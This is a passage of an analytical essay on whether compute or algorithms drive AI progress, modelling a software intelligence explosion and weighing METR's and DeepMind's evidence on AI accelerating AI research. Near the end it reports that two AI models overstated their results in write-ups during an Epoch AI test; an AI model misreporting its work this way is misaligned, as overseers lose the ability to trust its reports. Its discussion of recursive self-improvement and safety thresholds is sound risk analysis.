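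The selection can also distort the picture in the opposite direction. Few people write histories of secrets that leaked after a week, so famous secrets probably lasted longer than ordinary ones. Flyorov's inference is famous because he was right. People who noticed a similar gap in the journals and wrongly suspected a secret project would be much harder to find in the historical record, so Flyorov's success doesn't show how often such inferences are correct.

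## What difference does the attribution make to forecasts?

Suppose effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year, because each year developers use four times as much compute and better software makes it three times as productive. Two forecasters who agree on these past figures can still disagree about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. One who thinks the software gains come from a steady flow of new ideas will expect threefold growth to continue, while one who thinks they come mostly from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale will expect growth to nearly stop.

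### Four views of what drives progress

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute drives progress in the best AI models. If they are right, those models improve about as fast as developers can add chips. However, the study's data leave out reasoning models.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, thinks a few ideas open new uses for compute. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve models by applying a known method at larger scale. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do, so he thought the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. His company had less money for compute than its largest rivals, which gave him a reason to prefer this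 view.

Amodei describes many improvements, most of them small, that add up. He says companies usually spend the savings on a smarter model rather than a cheaper one.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects language models to level off and a new paradigm, closer to how the human brain learns, to overtake them. Since the brain runs on very little power, he thinks the new method could need surprisingly little compute. He guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take at most about 30 person-years of research. A year later, OpenAI's models began solving long-open mathematical problems, which counts against an early plateau, though mathematics suits reasoning training unusually well.

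The table gives what each view implies, which goes beyond what its holders have themselves predicted.

| View | If compute growth slows | If a rival has less compute | If AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute drives the frontier | The best models improve much more slowly | The rival stays behind | Small speed-up, because chips are still scarce |
| A few ideas open new uses for compute | Progress continues until the current ideas reach their limits | The rival can lead if it finds the next idea first | Depends on whether AI can find such ideas |
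| Many small improvements accumulate | Progress slows but continues | The rival follows some months behind | Large speed-up, because agents can test many small changes |
| A different paradigm is still to come | Little effect on when the paradigm arrives | A small group could overtake everyone | Little effect until the paradigm arrives, then very fast progress |

### Slower compute growth and weaker rivals

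Some proposals for controlling AI would deliberately slow compute growth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would achieve in five years what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The proposal would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, a step it describes as controversial.

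Forethought points out that algorithmic progress depends on scale, which weakens the case for restricting research. In the version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that it discusses, algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute requirement would then have halved about every 13 months instead of about every 7. At the slower rate, five years of research would make a capped run about 24 times as effective, instead of 243 times. Most of the 155-fold gain also comes from the Transformer, so a period without a discovery of that size would bring much less progress.

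The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic research while letting computing power grow, looks worse. *AI 2040*, another proposal, takes this approach and would let training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035. The problem is that the best methods become easy to notice at large scales. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the Transformer. Researchers there would notice even a badly built Transformer, because it might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

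Scale dependence also affects how soon a rival with less compute can reach the leader's present level. A rival that has a tenth of the leader's compute and never buys another chip would need about two years if software improves threefold a year, or one year if it improves tenfold. The wait is longer if both companies use a scale-dependent method like the invented one described earlier, whose gain doubles with every tenfold rise in the compute that the old method would need. The rival then has about 1/27 of the leader's effective compute and needs three years at the threefold rate. Distillation could shorten this a lot.

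### The feedback argument

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. If research were fully automated, better software would give a company more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further. People who think this loop could keep accelerating call the result a software intelligence explosion.

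Whether it runs away depends on the returns to research, r. If S is the efficiency of the software and R is all the research effort so far, the usual model is

S = Rʳ

Doubling R therefore multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, so efficiency doubles at r = 1 and quadruples at r = 2. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the research effort per year is proportional to S, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table lists these doubling times in months, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

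| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If r is below 1, improvements become harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows, and the feedback loop dies out. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. At r = 2, the model produces infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the growth.

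According to Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho, published estimates of r are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1. They are also based on the older figure of threefold software progress a year. If the true rate is Ho's newer guess of tenfold and researchers put in the same effort, r rises by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. An estimate of 0.6 would become almost 1.3, changing the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion.

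The model is also crude in treating software efficiency as one quantity. Running more copies of an AI researcher requires inference that uses less compute, but most estimates of software progress measure the compute needed for training.

### Compute as a bottleneck

Ho's second correction works in the opposite direction. The estimates of r attribute to research effort some gains that came partly from using old ideas in larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, those gains stop. The logarithm of 155 is about half that of 21,400, so if Forethought's figures applied generally, r would fall by half and the two corrections would almost cancel. This calculation is rough because Ho's tenfold rate includes post-training and the experiments behind the 155 do not.

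Experiments need compute too, so a company with a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips can give each of them only a hundredth as much computing power. They can't simply run smaller tests, because many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Others look bad at small scale but good at large scale, such as reasoning training, which needs a capable model to start from.

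One reply is that somebody may yet find methods that help a great deal at today's scale, or many that each help a little at every scale. Ho doubts that such methods are easy to find, because people would have found them already, but admits that a data centre full of AI researchers might find what people have missed. Another reply is that better data could get around the bottleneck. If much of past progress came from data, AI agents might keep the loop going by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, unless the benefit of better data also depends on scale.

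Forethought replies that if different methods become useful at different scales, the past rate of discovery is a poor guide to the future rate. An explosion that began when companies could train with 10³² FLOP might draw on many methods that are useless at 10²⁷. Scale dependence can therefore make an explosion seem less likely, because past progress needed growing compute, or more likely, because nobody knows how many methods remain to be found at larger scales.

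Ho concluded that an explosion had become less likely but remained possible. He estimated a roughly 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. He wrote this before any outsider had measured how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company.

### What Google DeepMind says about itself

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

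Outside tests fit the part about compute fairly well. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on a combined index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Argon generated about 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, so Google caught up partly by using more inference compute. "Organisational investment" is harder to interpret. It could mean larger teams or better coordination, but it could also include work that produced new methods.

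About seven weeks later, the company's account sounded different. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor behind the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He spoke after the company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

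The two statements could both be true. AI could be doing a lot of the work while progress stays on its old trend, if further gains have become harder. Things may also have changed between October and late November.

But the company had different reasons to make each statement. A finding of strong acceleration in the safety report would have implied higher risk and probably more precautions. The interview, after a series of launches, gave it a chance to impress customers and investors. In each setting, the company might well have said much the same thing whether or not it was true, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1. The steady index and the 88% are stronger evidence than the interview because they are specific measurements that an auditor could check.

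### An outside look at Anthropic

METR had much better access at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

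Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the rate of improvement before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

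In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) suggests a different interpretation of the same data, in which scores jumped once, when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, and have since risen 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the published graph well. If so, part of the acceleration was a one-time gain, perhaps from a bigger model, and forecasters should not extrapolate that part.

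Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is some evidence that Anthropic knows things about training that its rivals don't, although the confidential information could also be plans for computing power.

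METR's reviews also show that a developer and an outsider with access to the same data can reach different conclusions. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

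Developers' estimates are not always less accurate than outsiders', however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's assessment.

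The attribution now has practical consequences for Anthropic. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs. A company with such a policy therefore has a reason to attribute its progress to compute. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

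### What a doubled pace says about the bottleneck

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It will compound if and only if r exceeds 1.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. Scarce compute would interfere at the second stage. A twofold speed-up that came mainly from added labour rules out the view that labour is nearly useless without more chips, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

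If progress doubled without much more research effort, each unit of effort must have produced more, perhaps because reinforcement learning was new and offered easy gains. That would strengthen the third stage even if AI didn't cause the speed-up. So anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to raise their estimate of at least one stage, unless the cause is extra compute, an explanation METR rejects.

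Davidson now expects AI research to become fully automated much sooner, but he thinks an explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely than he did before. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic's supply of chips wasn't fixed, though, so we can't tell from its record how fast AI researchers would improve software without larger training runs. Only a long period of constant compute would test that directly.

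### Can AI invent a training method?

A benchmark trend can't show whether AI systems are finding new ideas or just doing more of the known kinds of work. Epoch AI tested the first possibility more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

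This is consistent with AI speeding up the accumulation of small improvements while people still supply the larger ideas. Faster small improvements would be enough for a large acceleration if Amodei is right about where progress comes from, but not if Sutskever is.

However, the test covered only one method and two models, and it put the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose the human method after it had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would presumably also fail to match a particular recent success, and the field as a whole succeeds because many groups try different things. A company can run thousands of agents on far more compute, using stronger models than the two tested. A fairer comparison would give human teams and AI agents the same unsolved problem and the same number of chips.
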